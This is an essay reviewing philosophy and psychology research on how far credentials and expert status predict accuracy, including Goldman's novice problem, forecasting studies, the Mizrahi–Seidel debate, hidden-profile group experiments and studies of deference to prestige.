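Guessing who is right is harder still when two experts with similar credentials disagree. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice could reasonably trust one more than the other. His *novice* has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in those opinions to use them, and has no time to train. A scientist can judge another scientist partly by how far their opinions match, but a novice has no opinions they trust enough to compare. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict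 each other. The juror didn't see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

He suggests five kinds of evidence that a novice might use in a similar way. Credentials supply only some of them:

| Kind of evidence | What the novice can look for | What a credential contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Whether one expert answers the other's points and gets no answer back | Nothing |
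| Agreement | How many other experts take each side | A little: its holder probably accepts the basics of the field |
| Appraisals by other experts | Ratings, degrees, posts, accreditation | This is what a credential is |
| Interests and biases | Who pays each expert, and what they stand to gain | Very little, unless a job title reveals an employer |
| Track record | Earlier answers that anyone can now check | Something, if the people who awarded it looked at results |

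Novices usually can't tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true. Goldman thinks they can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, and take this as a sign that the first has more expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give those too. Rebuttals can also mislead novices. When Scott Alexander alternated between reading Velikovsky and his critics, whichever side he had read last seemed to have answered everything.

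Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies funded. That gap doesn't prove bias by itself, since companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. But it would help a novice to know who paid for a study, which the researchers' doctorates wouldn't reveal.

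### What a degree certifies

Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement. Examiners pass a student who has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and who knows, or at least believes, what they regard as the basic facts. So a degree is only as reliable as the examiners' grasp of the subject. Even if a college of homeopaths ran strict and honest examinations, its diplomas would show only that graduates know homeopathy, not that they can cure patients.

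This also affects how much a novice should make of a crowd of qualified people on one side. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H, and then the novice learns that Y believes it too. Goldman shows that the likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y blindly believes whatever X does, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. It also adds none if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is no more likely to do so when X is right. For Y's agreement to count, Y must be at least somewhat more likely to agree with X's true beliefs than with the false ones.

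Suppose expert X's belief has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a novice's probability that the claim is true from 0.50 to 0.80. If a second expert, Y, would agree with 90% of X's true beliefs and 60% of the false ones, Y's agreement raises the combined ratio to 6 and the probability to 0.86. Two independent experts, each with a ratio of 4, would raise it to 0.94. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable, independent thinkers can outweigh a larger group, and he wouldn't advise a novice to side with creationists if they came to outnumber evolutionary biologists.

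Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but thinks Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. One difficulty is that followers may have chosen X because X had been right before, in which case the size of the following is some evidence that X is reliable. Goldman's formula can allow for this, because such followers are more likely to support X when X is right, but then they aren't the mindless followers in his examples.

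### Predictions that anyone can check

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice who can't answer a question in astronomy can't mark an astronomer's answer either, but Goldman argues that the same question may be easy for the novice at another time. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. A novice can also see that a repaired air conditioner works, or that a spacecraft has landed on the Moon.

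Luck is a poor explanation for many of these successes because there were so many ways to be wrong. A doctor who picks a drug that works, for example, has chosen from tens of thousands.

Credentials get some of their value from evidence about the people who grant them. If a novice has good evidence that certain astronomers know their subject, it is reasonable to think that the people they train and certify know it too. But a credential is indirect evidence, and it can be weaker than the evidence about the astronomers themselves. A good astronomer may be a lax examiner, or may certify someone who then stops learning.

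### Ranking 123 scientists

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for *Expert Status and Performance*. The 123 participants worked in fields such as quarantine, public health and ecology. Some had decades of experience and others were close to novices. One had 270 publications, and several had none.

Participants introduced themselves briefly, and then each privately scored everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about their field. The average score each person received from the others measured their status. Participants then received five to ten questions about quantities and probabilities, with answers drawn from sources such as regulatory databases and results not yet published. They wrote down their estimates, saw and usually discussed everyone else's, and answered again in private.

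Workshop participants largely agreed about who would do well. The correlation between the scores people gave themselves and the scores others gave them was 0.85, where 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they show no such relationship. More experienced people got higher scores in every workshop, even those where most participants had never met.

The scores were much less successful at predicting who would be accurate. In this table, a positive number means that people with higher status gave more accurate answers:

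| Workshop | People compared | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Biosecurity, New Zealand | 24 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status is a poor guide to performance. But it was probably of some use. With only 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, and most of the correlations in the table are positive. Weighted by group size, all the correlations together average about 0.18 both before and after discussion. If that is the true figure, status accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy between people.

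Each group included at least one person who was consistently fairly accurate, but the others couldn't tell who it was. The researchers thought only a test could identify that person.

They also found that in all but one workshop, the average answer after discussion was about as good as the highest-status person's answers, or better. That comparison is a little unfair to the highest-status people because it uses the answers they gave before the discussion.

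### Professors and students forecast an experiment

DellaVigna and Pope (2016) used a larger sample and a more precise test in *Predicting Experimental Results*. They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The task had 18 versions, each with a different way of motivating people. Some paid a bonus for every hundred points, for example, while others gave money to charity or told workers how others had done. 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists who had taken part in conferences on human behaviour, saw the average scores for three versions and forecast the averages for the other 15.

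As a group, the academics did well. Their average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and missed by about 5% of the average score. Individual academics missed by about 8%, and the average forecast beat 96% of them.

Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and more frequently cited academics also tended to do worse. Having published on the kind of motivation in question made no difference, nor did having used these online workers in one's own research. PhD students in economics did at least as well as the academics.

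On this measure, people further from the subject did worse. Undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the academics, business students clearly less accurate, and online workers much less accurate. But all these groups were as good as the academics at putting the 15 versions in order. The online workers tended to misjudge the general level of effort, which threw off all their forecasts without affecting the order. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the online workers' forecasts, the resulting order had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.83 for the academics. So training would help someone predict how many points a bonus would produce, but not which motivator works best.

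A short test of skill predicted accuracy better than status did. The researchers used each person's accuracy in forecasting one simple version with a cash bonus to predict their accuracy on the others. Non-academics who were 100 points closer on that forecast were about 30 points closer on the rest, while academics who were 100 points closer were only 9 points closer on the rest. By combining such tests with measures of effort and confidence, the researchers could pick out the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students. This group beat the academics by 15% on forecasts not used to select them.

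The academics had wrongly predicted that their most cited colleagues would be more accurate than the rest and that PhD students would be less accurate.

Both studies mostly compared people who had already been selected in some way. The workshop organisers invited people with relevant training, and DellaVigna and Pope wrote only to researchers they had some connection with. Credentials may separate experts from the public fairly well even if further credentials do little to identify the best expert. Burgman and colleagues note that experts usually estimate facts in their own field better than laypeople.

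### Is an expert's word weak evidence?

In *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi (2013) argues that an expert's word alone is a weak reason to accept a claim. He argues that it would have to make the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that research shows it doesn't.

Much of Mizrahi's evidence comes from forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from academics, economists, policymakers and journalists over many years, and found them only slightly more accurate than chance. Mizrahi adds that later work overturns about two-thirds of the findings in top medical journals within a few years, that one diagnosis in twelve is wrong enough to risk serious harm, and that professionals make more errors in tax returns than ordinary people do. He also mentions the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, who announced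 in 1989 that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, a result other laboratories couldn't reproduce.

He asks whether you would trust a watch that is right 55% of the time. That accuracy is of little use for a yes-or-no question, where it gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, but a watch can show 720 different times. If one showed the right minute 55% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, the minute it showed would be nearly 900 times as likely to be correct as any other given minute. How often a guess would be right depends on the number of possible answers, as Goldman's example of the doctor and the thousands of drugs suggests. If one diagnosis in twelve is dangerously wrong, the other eleven are not, and guessing would be unlikely to do that well.

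One of Seidel's replies in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water* (2014) is that an expert by definition knows a lot about a subject, so anyone who does no better than chance was only taken for an expert. He acknowledges that if you withdraw the title from every expert who turns out to be unreliable, no evidence could ever count against experts. This definition also wouldn't help a novice, who can see only who is taken for an expert.

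His better reply is that experts don't only make predictions. A historian who tells students when a treaty was signed is reporting something the field has settled, and is far more likely to be right than when predicting the next war. Even if historians predict no better than chance, that isn't evidence that they get dates wrong. Seidel also points out that nearly all of Mizrahi's evidence comes from politics, medicine, psychology and economics, where many causes interact. Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, similarly argues that Mizrahi is right about predictions, but that this shouldn't discredit expert opinion in general.

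Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, thinks both sides have overlooked how confidently the experts stated their claims. Economists often acknowledge that their forecasts may be wrong. A tentative forecast may be a strong reason for tentative belief even though it is a weak reason for firm belief. Botting uses the term *doubt-preservation* for the principle that a listener shouldn't be surer of a claim than the expert who made it. He also notes that several of Mizrahi's examples compare experts with amateurs instead of with chance. If amateurs usually fill in their tax returns correctly, an accountant who does slightly worse is still a good source.

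Doubt-preservation is a sensible rule when you rely on one expert, but if two independent experts are each 80% sure of the same claim, you can reasonably be surer than either. The rule also works only if experts express as much doubt as they should. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites studies that found doctors, lawyers, engineers and others to be overconfident. A listener who matched their confidence would be overconfident too.

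Mizrahi's paper is mainly about whether experts escape the biases that affect everyone else. He searched a research database and found 17 relevant studies, none of which showed that experts were immune. In studies he cites elsewhere in the paper, an irrelevant starting figure influenced estate agents' valuations, and the order of hypothetical cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgements. One of the 17 did find that clinicians were less prone than students to favour evidence for what they already believed.

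A biased judgement can still be evidence, just as a bathroom scale that always reads a kilogram too high still gives a good estimate of your weight. Mizrahi concludes that experts' judgements aren't evidence unless something else justifies trusting them. To show that experts are unreliable, he would need to know how far the biases move their answers from the truth, but most of these studies compare experts with novices instead.

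Seidel also objects that Mizrahi undermines his own argument by relying on experts for the evidence that experts are unreliable. Mizrahi answers that he trusts those researchers as professionals who follow proper procedures, and doesn't simply take their word for what is true. This answer seems weak, as Botting says. Mizrahi didn't watch the experiments, so he has only the researchers' word that they took place. And if good procedure makes their conclusions trustworthy, it should make other scientists' conclusions trustworthy too. Mizrahi has since replied, in *You Will Respect My Authoritah!?*, that Botting's objections miss their target.

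### What makes a credential informative

Tetlock's forecasters often waited years to learn whether they had been right, and could easily explain away their failures. Weather forecasters find out the next day. Burgman and colleagues say that weather forecasters' judgement improves with experience, and think this is because the feedback is quick and clear and each forecast is attributed to a named person. So a long career is better evidence of skill in a weather forecaster than in a political commentator.

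The evidence on forecasting therefore applies to only some expert claims. It applies well to a professor's prediction of what a new policy will do, much less to a professor's explanation of what a standard statistical test measures, and hardly at all to an astronomer's eclipse tables. Mathematics had settled methods long before computers checked proofs, and specialists rejected Atiyah's proof within days. But a mathematician's guess about how soon someone will solve an open problem is a forecast, and a Fields Medal may not make it much better than anyone else's.

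A credential also has to select people for the right thing. Suppose that half of the candidates in a field are strong and answer 90% of its questions correctly, while the other half are weak and answer 60%. The table compares three ways of awarding a credential (the numbers are invented):

| How the credential selects | Accuracy of people who have it | Accuracy of people who don't |
|---|---|---|
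| On performance: 90% of strong and 20% of weak candidates get it | 85% | 63% |
| On something loosely related: 60% and 40% | 78% | 72% |
| On something unrelated: 50% and 50% | 75% | 75% |

The same candidates, with the same skills, produce a gap of about 21 points under one system and none under another. You can't tell from the credential alone which system produced it, so you need to know what the examiners or the prize committee looked at. Publications, for example, show that someone can produce work that referees accept, which isn't quite the same skill as estimating how many frogs live in a pond.

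Further awards tend to add less information about who is likely to be right. Suppose a prize of the loosely related kind goes only to people who already hold the performance-based credential. Most of them are strong, so winners are right 86% of the time and the others 83%, a difference of 3 points. The same prize would have made a difference of 6 points among all the candidates. This may partly explain why rank and citations were such weak predictors of accuracy among DellaVigna and Pope's academics.

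A credential's value also depends on who is listening. Seidel says his friends at the sports club greet him as their philosophy expert, which never happens at philosophy conferences. His friends are right, because he knows far more philosophy than they do. At these conferences nearly everyone has a doctorate, so having one doesn't help anyone decide whom to believe.

### Experts outside their field

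A speaker can have excellent credentials in the wrong subject. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it *epistemic trespassing* when experts judge questions in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers ran trials and found no such effect, but Pauling stood by his claim.

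Experts who speak outside their own field may lack the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. Those who lack only the evidence can catch up by reading, but those who lack the skills may read everything, still misjudge it, and have trouble noticing their mistake. Success in their own field may make this worse, because people who are used to being right have less reason to expect to be wrong.

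Many questions belong to several fields at once, so experts can't always stay inside their own. Whether a chemical in drinking water is dangerous depends on chemistry, medicine and statistics, and few people are expert in all three. Experts who work outside their field sometimes say that their skills transfer, and sometimes they're right. A statistician can find an error in a medical paper without knowing any medicine. But they need to show that their skills apply to the particular question, and a prize in their own field doesn't show that.

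Audiences often can't tell where a speaker's expertise ends. Seidel cites the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who described how a few physicists spent more than twenty years casting doubt on the dangers of tobacco smoke and on human-caused climate change. The physicists had done almost no research on these subjects, but newspapers quoted them as experts. They were distinguished scientists, so confirming their credentials would only have misled readers further. Readers had to check which subjects those credentials covered.

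### Judging an influential writer by his predictions

Some people become influential in a field without formal credentials in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the study of dangers from advanced AI and thinks such AI will probably kill everyone. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel (2022) argued that readers were giving Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky had thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone and had developed many of its main arguments, but thought that a poor track record at least cancelled this out.

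Garfinkel's examples were mostly old. Until at least 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he argued that powerful nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly by 2010 and lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his own team had a substantial chance of building human-level AI before 2010.

Several people objected that these predictions shouldn't count. Yudkowsky's website had long told readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of a different person, and one commenter compared using such work to digging up somebody's school essay. Garfinkel replied that few students found an organisation and spend years working on the ideas in an essay. He also thought the nanotechnology prediction was unusually relevant because it closely resembled the current one about AI. That seems a fair reason to count it, though perhaps with less weight because of its age. The prediction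 about Yudkowsky's team is weaker evidence, since someone who gives an event a substantial chance isn't proved wrong when it doesn't happen.

Another complaint was that the post listed only failures. Garfinkel had said that he cherry-picked them, but that doesn't tell a reader how much to discount them. Suppose you want to know whether someone is right 90% or 60% of the time. If you choose two of their predictions at random and both are wrong, that result is 16 times as likely for a 60% person as for a 90% person. But if a critic searches 20 predictions for two failures, the critic would almost certainly find two for the 60% person and would have a 61% chance of finding two for the 90% person. Finding two failures this way is only about 1.6 times as likely for the 60% person. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have explained how he found his examples, and that he hadn't done enough to support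 his claim about how far to defer.

One critic, a researcher in the field, thought the whole method favoured the wrong people. He argued that most researchers have no embarrassing predictions because they have never made a big claim, and that people who open up a new subject must expect a mixed track record. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would correct for this and still give his general outlook a lot of weight. Garfinkel answered that having important ideas first is different from assigning them the right probability. The first person to take a theory seriously may have done so before the evidence justified it, and may be too attached to it afterwards.

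They were partly talking about different uses of an expert. Someone looking for ideas to investigate can learn a lot from a person who is often wrong, because a bad idea wastes only the time spent examining it. But dividing money between AI and other dangers requires accurate probabilities, because a 5% risk may call for a very different decision from a 99% risk.

Some people disliked the exercise altogether. One commenter didn't want it to become acceptable to attack someone's general credibility instead of engaging with their arguments. Garfinkel largely agreed about specialists, and said it would be a bad sign if the most involved people gave track records more than about a fifth of the space they gave to arguments. But he thought someone with only ten hours to spend on the risks of nanotechnology might do best to spend most of them working out whom to trust.

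## How do known credentials change what a group discusses?

Credentials can change which evidence a group considers as well as how it weighs that evidence. In a meeting, people's ideas about who is an expert affect who speaks, which facts come up and which ones the group returns to. Someone reading alone, by contrast, can decide how far to trust an author without changing what the author wrote.

Psychologists study this with the *hidden profile*, a group task in which the best answer appears only if members pool facts that each holds alone. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, give a simple example. Three board members have to choose between buying company A and company B. There are six arguments for A and three for B, all equally strong. Everyone knows the arguments for B, but each person knows only two of the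 arguments for A (the names here are invented):

| Board member | Arguments for A | Arguments for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | a1, a2 | b1, b2, b3 |
| Omar | a3, a4 | b1, b2, b3 |
| Lena | a5, a6 | b1, b2, b3 |
| All three together | six | three |

Each of them sees B ahead by three arguments to two, so a vote at the start would be unanimous for the wrong company, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Averaging their opinions wouldn't help either, because none of them starts out preferring A. To change sides, each needs to hear at least two of the four arguments the others hold.

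### Why groups go over what everyone knows

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the original experiment, run with students at Miami University in Ohio. Groups of four chose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of the groups chose A. In other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. The members of each group together still had A's complete profile, but only 18% of these groups chose him.

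The researchers had told everyone that other members might have information they lacked, so the students had a reason to ask. But discussion mostly strengthened the views they came in with. In one version of the experiment, support for candidate B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. Seven of the groups with incomplete profiles chose A, and each included at least two people who had preferred him from the start.

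Later experiments have tested professionals as well as students on business decisions, medical diagnoses and criminal cases. Brodbeck and colleagues report that groups without special help usually solved between 0% and 30% of hidden profiles.

Part of the explanation is simple probability. A fact that everyone knows will come up unless all of them leave it out, while a fact that one person knows depends on that person alone. If each person mentions any given fact they know with probability p, a group of n people will hear a shared fact with probability

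1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* (Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, 2005) reports an experiment in which groups of six mentioned 21% of the facts that only one member had and 70% of the facts that all six had. A rough calculation suggests that this gap could arise even if nobody held anything back, because six people could have mentioned each shared fact. If each member independently had a 21% chance of mentioning any fact they knew, the group would mention 76% of the facts that all six had.

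If the board members mentioned their separate arguments at the same rate of 21%, each of them would have only a 20% chance of hearing the two or more they need. At a rate of 50%, that chance would be 69%. Getting people to say somewhat more of what only they know could therefore make a large difference to the decision.

But probability doesn't explain everything. Groups also repeat shared facts more often once someone has mentioned them, and rate them as more credible and important. Brodbeck and colleagues think this is partly because other members can confirm a shared fact. Someone who mentions a fact nobody else has seen has to vouch for it alone. In one experiment that Abele and colleagues describe, people were more willing to mention such facts when the group could check them against written information at hand.

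People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer and to find fault with facts that count against it. This may be the hardest part of the problem to fix. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, removed the two usual group failures, too little discussion of unshared facts and agreeing too early. People still hardly ever found the best answer. They had formed a view from their first few facts and seem to have judged the later ones by it.

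In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), three-person groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Professionals also talk more about information they have in common. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases to diagnose. The physicians were more likely to discuss the facts they all had, and brought them up earlier. Abele and colleagues studied senior executives who were choosing a president for a division of an imaginary company. The executives decided which parts of a large file to read, and they talked more about what several of them had read.

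The executives may have had a better reason to focus on widely known facts, because when people choose what to read, the facts that many of them look up may well be the important ones. Abele and colleagues found that an item's general popularity among executives predicted whether a group discussed it. The number of group members who had read it predicted whether they repeated it, and repetition predicted whether it appeared in their written summary. Executives whose knowledge overlapped most with everyone else's also had the most influence. This is a problem for a specialist, whose main value to a group may be knowing what the others don't.

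These experiments don't show that groups usually decide badly, because the researchers arranged for the shared facts to be misleading. When the shared facts support the right answer, as they often will, a group that discusses little else can still reach it. The experiments show how a group can fail to use what its members know, but not how often this happens in real committees.

### Telling a group who knows what

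Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, tested whether it helps to label people as experts. Students read about a murder and met in groups of three to pick the culprit. Each member had read a different version of the story that left out some important clues, but together the group had all of them. In some groups, the researchers announced who had extra information about each suspect. These groups mentioned more of the unshared clues and were more likely to identify the murderer.

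The researchers also tried telling individual members in advance that they would receive more information about a particular suspect, without telling the rest of the group, but this didn't help. A member who knows they have extra clues can study them closely and decide to speak up. But the others have no reason to ask about that suspect, or to listen when an unfamiliar clue comes up. Stasser and colleagues conclude that members have to recognise one another's responsibility for different parts of the information.

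A public label may also make an unfamiliar fact easier to believe. When only one member knows a fact, nobody else can confirm it. In the coin-flip model of source reliability, one speaker with a 0.9 chance of being reliable is about as convincing as two independent speakers with a 0.6 chance each. So if learning that a speaker has the file on this suspect raises a listener's trust from 0.6 to 0.9, the label adds about as much support as a second speaker confirming the fact.

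These students were experts only in the sense that they had read more about one suspect. They had no more training than anyone else and no better judgement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that it helps a group to know which members have which facts, but it doesn't show that groups gain from knowing who has a doctorate.

Franz and Larson (2002), in *The Impact of Experts on Information Sharing During Group Discussion*, separated the effect of having an expert from the effect of knowing who the expert is. A third of their groups had an expert whom everyone could identify, a third had one nobody had pointed out, and a third had none. As expected, experts contributed more information, especially when the group knew who they were. The other members contributed no more than usual, although Franz and Larson had expected experts to draw more out of them.

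This is a problem, though perhaps not a serious one, for the idea that labels work by making people ask questions. A member who asks the expert a good question may bring out new facts without contributing any. It also matters that each suspect in the murder mystery groups had someone responsible for them. If only one person has a label, the rest may reasonably conclude that their job is to listen.

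Franz and Larson asked half their groups to find a correct answer and half to give an opinion, and this also affected how much the experts shared. In an earlier murder mystery experiment, *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992), 67% of the groups led to believe they had enough clues to solve the case found the culprit, compared with 35% of those led to believe they could only make a judgement. Two panels with the same experts may therefore use them quite differently, depending on whether members think the question has a correct answer or is a matter of opinion.

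*Member Awareness of Expertise, Information Sharing, Information Weighting, and Group Decision Making* reports an experiment that varied how many group members knew who the expert was. The discussion of unshared facts shifted when more than half of the members knew before they started, which would mean three people in a committee of five. Members' reports of how much weight they gave such facts followed the same pattern, though a statistical estimate of the weights fitted several patterns about equally well. A reputation that only two insiders know about may therefore have little effect on the discussion, while a title on a name card is visible to everyone.

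### When labels stop helping

People who already know one another may not need labels. In a chapter on how groups coordinate, Wittenbaum and colleagues (1998) describe an experiment in which pairs of people, either real couples or strangers, memorised lists of words. For half of the couples and half of the stranger pairs, the researchers made one person responsible for some topics and the other for the rest. Assigning these roles helped the strangers, but the couples did best without them and worst with them. The researchers thought the roles had interfered with what each partner already knew about the other's interests and abilities.

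Working together can teach a group who knows what more accurately than a label could. In another experiment in that chapter, people learned to assemble part of a radio, either alone or alongside the people they would later work with. A week later, the groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure, built better radios, and trusted one another's skills more. A panel of strangers would probably gain more from being told who knows what than would a research group that has worked together for ten years.

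Relying on experts can also leave gaps. Wittenbaum and colleagues had students read about candidates for student office. The students expected to recall the details later with other people who were "experts" on topics such as campus crime or dormitory life, and they remembered less about the topics the others were supposed to cover. This is efficient if the expert remembers, but two people who share a specialism may each leave it to the other. An expert's mistake is also harder to catch when nobody else has read the material.

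Brodbeck and colleagues note that labelled experts tend to talk about subjects outside their expertise, where they are likely to bring up things everybody already knows. Few groups have a norm against this, so an expert can take up much of a discussion while adding little to it.

All of this assumes that experts want to help. *Assigned Experts with Competitive Goals Withhold Information in Group Decision Making* (Toma et al., 2013) reports experimental evidence that some do not. People labelled as experts learn that they have information the others lack, which gives them a reason to speak if they want the group to succeed but may give them a reason to keep quiet if they are competing with their colleagues. In the example, Omar might keep a3 and a4 to himself so that he could look cleverer than Ruth later. If she and Lena also said little, the board would still buy company B.

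Expert discussion is often partly competitive. Two scientists on a panel may be competing for the same grant, or one may want to publish a result before telling anyone about it. If the group has been told who knows what, the others at least know whom to press. That person may still not answer fully, and the others may never find out what they missed.

### Prestige and the right to be heard

Most credentials are much less specific than the labels in these experiments, which pointed to particular facts. *Status characteristics theory*, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and others developed, explains how a general sign of rank can give someone influence over unrelated questions.

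According to the theory, people in a group quickly form expectations about who will be good at the task. They may base these on a *specific* characteristic, such as skill at the task itself, or on a *diffuse* one, such as occupation, race or gender, that people associate with general competence. They tend to treat a diffuse characteristic as relevant unless something shows that it isn't. Members who are expected to do better then get more chances to speak, and the others agree with them more readily.

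Such expectations can seem to confirm themselves. Wittenbaum and colleagues imagine Ann, whose colleagues assume she is less able because she is a woman. They interrupt her and value her ideas less, so she has few chances to show what she can do, which makes her look less able. If she had the best solution, the group would lose it. She might eventually accept the easy jobs they give her. The same could easily happen to a junior researcher among professors.

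Juries are a useful test because jurors' occupations usually have little to do with the case. In *Social Status in Jury Deliberations* (1957), Strodtbeck, James and Hawkins played recorded trials to mock juries drawn from real jury pools. Business owners tended to speak more than labourers, and juries were more likely to choose them as foreman. This fits the theory, though business owners may also have had more practice speaking in meetings. The difference in speaking time alone doesn't show that the juries reached worse verdicts.

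The best-known study of deference in medicine is *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* by Hofling and colleagues (1966). A man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses at work and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, although the label on the box gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. Hospital rules didn't allow such orders by telephone, and the nurses had never heard of the man. An observer stopped 21 of the 22 on their way to give the drug, which was in fact a harmless substitute. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused.

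The nurses had only the caller's word that he was a doctor, and the information they needed to challenge him was printed on the box. But they had never seen the drug before and had no time to discuss it. In *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, Rank and Jacobson (1977) instead used an excessive dose of Valium, a drug their nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 nurses were ready to give it.

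Both things changed at once, and eleven years had passed, so we can't tell which mattered more. Knowing the drug probably made the order look wrong to the nurses, and a colleague could confirm that it was. The second study shows that a doctor's title doesn't always silence nurses, though it may do so most easily when they are alone and unsure of the facts.

### How much weight can one person safely have?

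Prestige can also make a group less accurate by concentrating influence in one person, even if nobody feels intimidated. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) studied this in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, with 1,360 people in online groups of 40. Participants estimated quantities from pictures, then saw the average answer of the people they were linked to and revised their own answer twice.

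In one experiment, everyone in some groups had the same number of links, and the group's average moved closer to the truth as people revised their answers. In other groups, one person was linked to everyone else, and the average moved towards that person's answer. Whether this made the average more or less accurate depended on whether the pull was towards the truth. The central people had no special prestige or skill, so the experiment isolates the effect of everyone listening to the same person.

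Giving one person's estimate more weight can make a group less accurate. If nine people's estimates are each off by about 1 unit, in unrelated directions, their equally weighted average will typically be off by a third of a unit. The table shows what happens when one person counts for more and the other eight share the remaining weight equally. The last column gives the break-even point. The group becomes more accurate only if the dominant person's own error is smaller than this while the others are still off by 1 unit.

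| Weight on the dominant person | Group's typical error if all nine are equally good | Dominant person's error at the break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 11% (equal weights) | 0.33 | – |
| 25% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Giving one person a quarter of the weight does little harm even if they are no more accurate than the rest. But a person who decides half the outcome has to be nearly twice as accurate as their colleagues to justify that weight. In the workshops that Burgman and colleagues ran, status did little to identify people that accurate. A dominant person needs less of an advantage if the others' errors run in the same direction, because averaging then removes less of the error.

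Speaking first can influence a group in much the same way as having an opinion that carries more weight. If a famous member gives the first estimate and four of the other eight move most of the way towards it, the group will hear five similar answers and may mistake them for independent agreement. This is one reason some expert panels keep answers anonymous.

*When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) reports experiments in which groups did badly when researchers told members how well each had performed and then gave the final decision to the worst performer. Giving that person the final decision without the feedback didn't have the same effect. Accurate feedback helped people recognise who was good at the task, but when they knew that the person in charge wasn't good at it, they thought the arrangement less fair and expected less success.

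The experiments suggest that revealing who a group's experts are may do harm if the group can't act on that knowledge. For example, if a committee finds out that its junior statistician is the best judge of a question but still lets the senior chair decide it, members may put in less effort or stop offering what they know. The experiments don't settle which of these happens.

### Knowing the file and holding the chair

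Suppose a panel is reviewing a new drug. The chair could introduce one member by saying "Dr Shah has read the reports on liver damage" or "Dr Shah is a professor at a leading medical school". After the first introduction, the others know what to ask her about and have no reason to defer to her on the drug's price. After the second, they may defer to her on both liver damage and price, without knowing that she has read the reports.

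The experiments support the first kind of introduction fairly well, at least among people who have just met and share a goal. But the labels in the murder mystery were always accurate, because the researchers handed out the clues themselves. On a real panel, somebody has to find out what Dr Shah has read, and she may overstate it. If her label were wrong, the group would probably put its questions to the wrong person and take her guesses for facts from the file.

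The evidence about prestige is less direct. The jury study measured who spoke, the nurses weren't in a group discussion, and the people at the centre of Becker and colleagues' networks had no prestige. Together, these studies make it plausible that general standing can distort a group's judgement. The natural test would be to give the same group a specific label in one condition and a prestigious title in another, but none of them did this.

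Many credentials fall somewhere between the two. "Cardiologist" is a specific label when the panel is discussing heart rhythms, but mostly prestige when it is discussing how to design a trial, so the same label can direct a group to the right person for one question and the wrong person for another. A chair may therefore have to say who knows what about each question, rather than introduce everyone once at the start.

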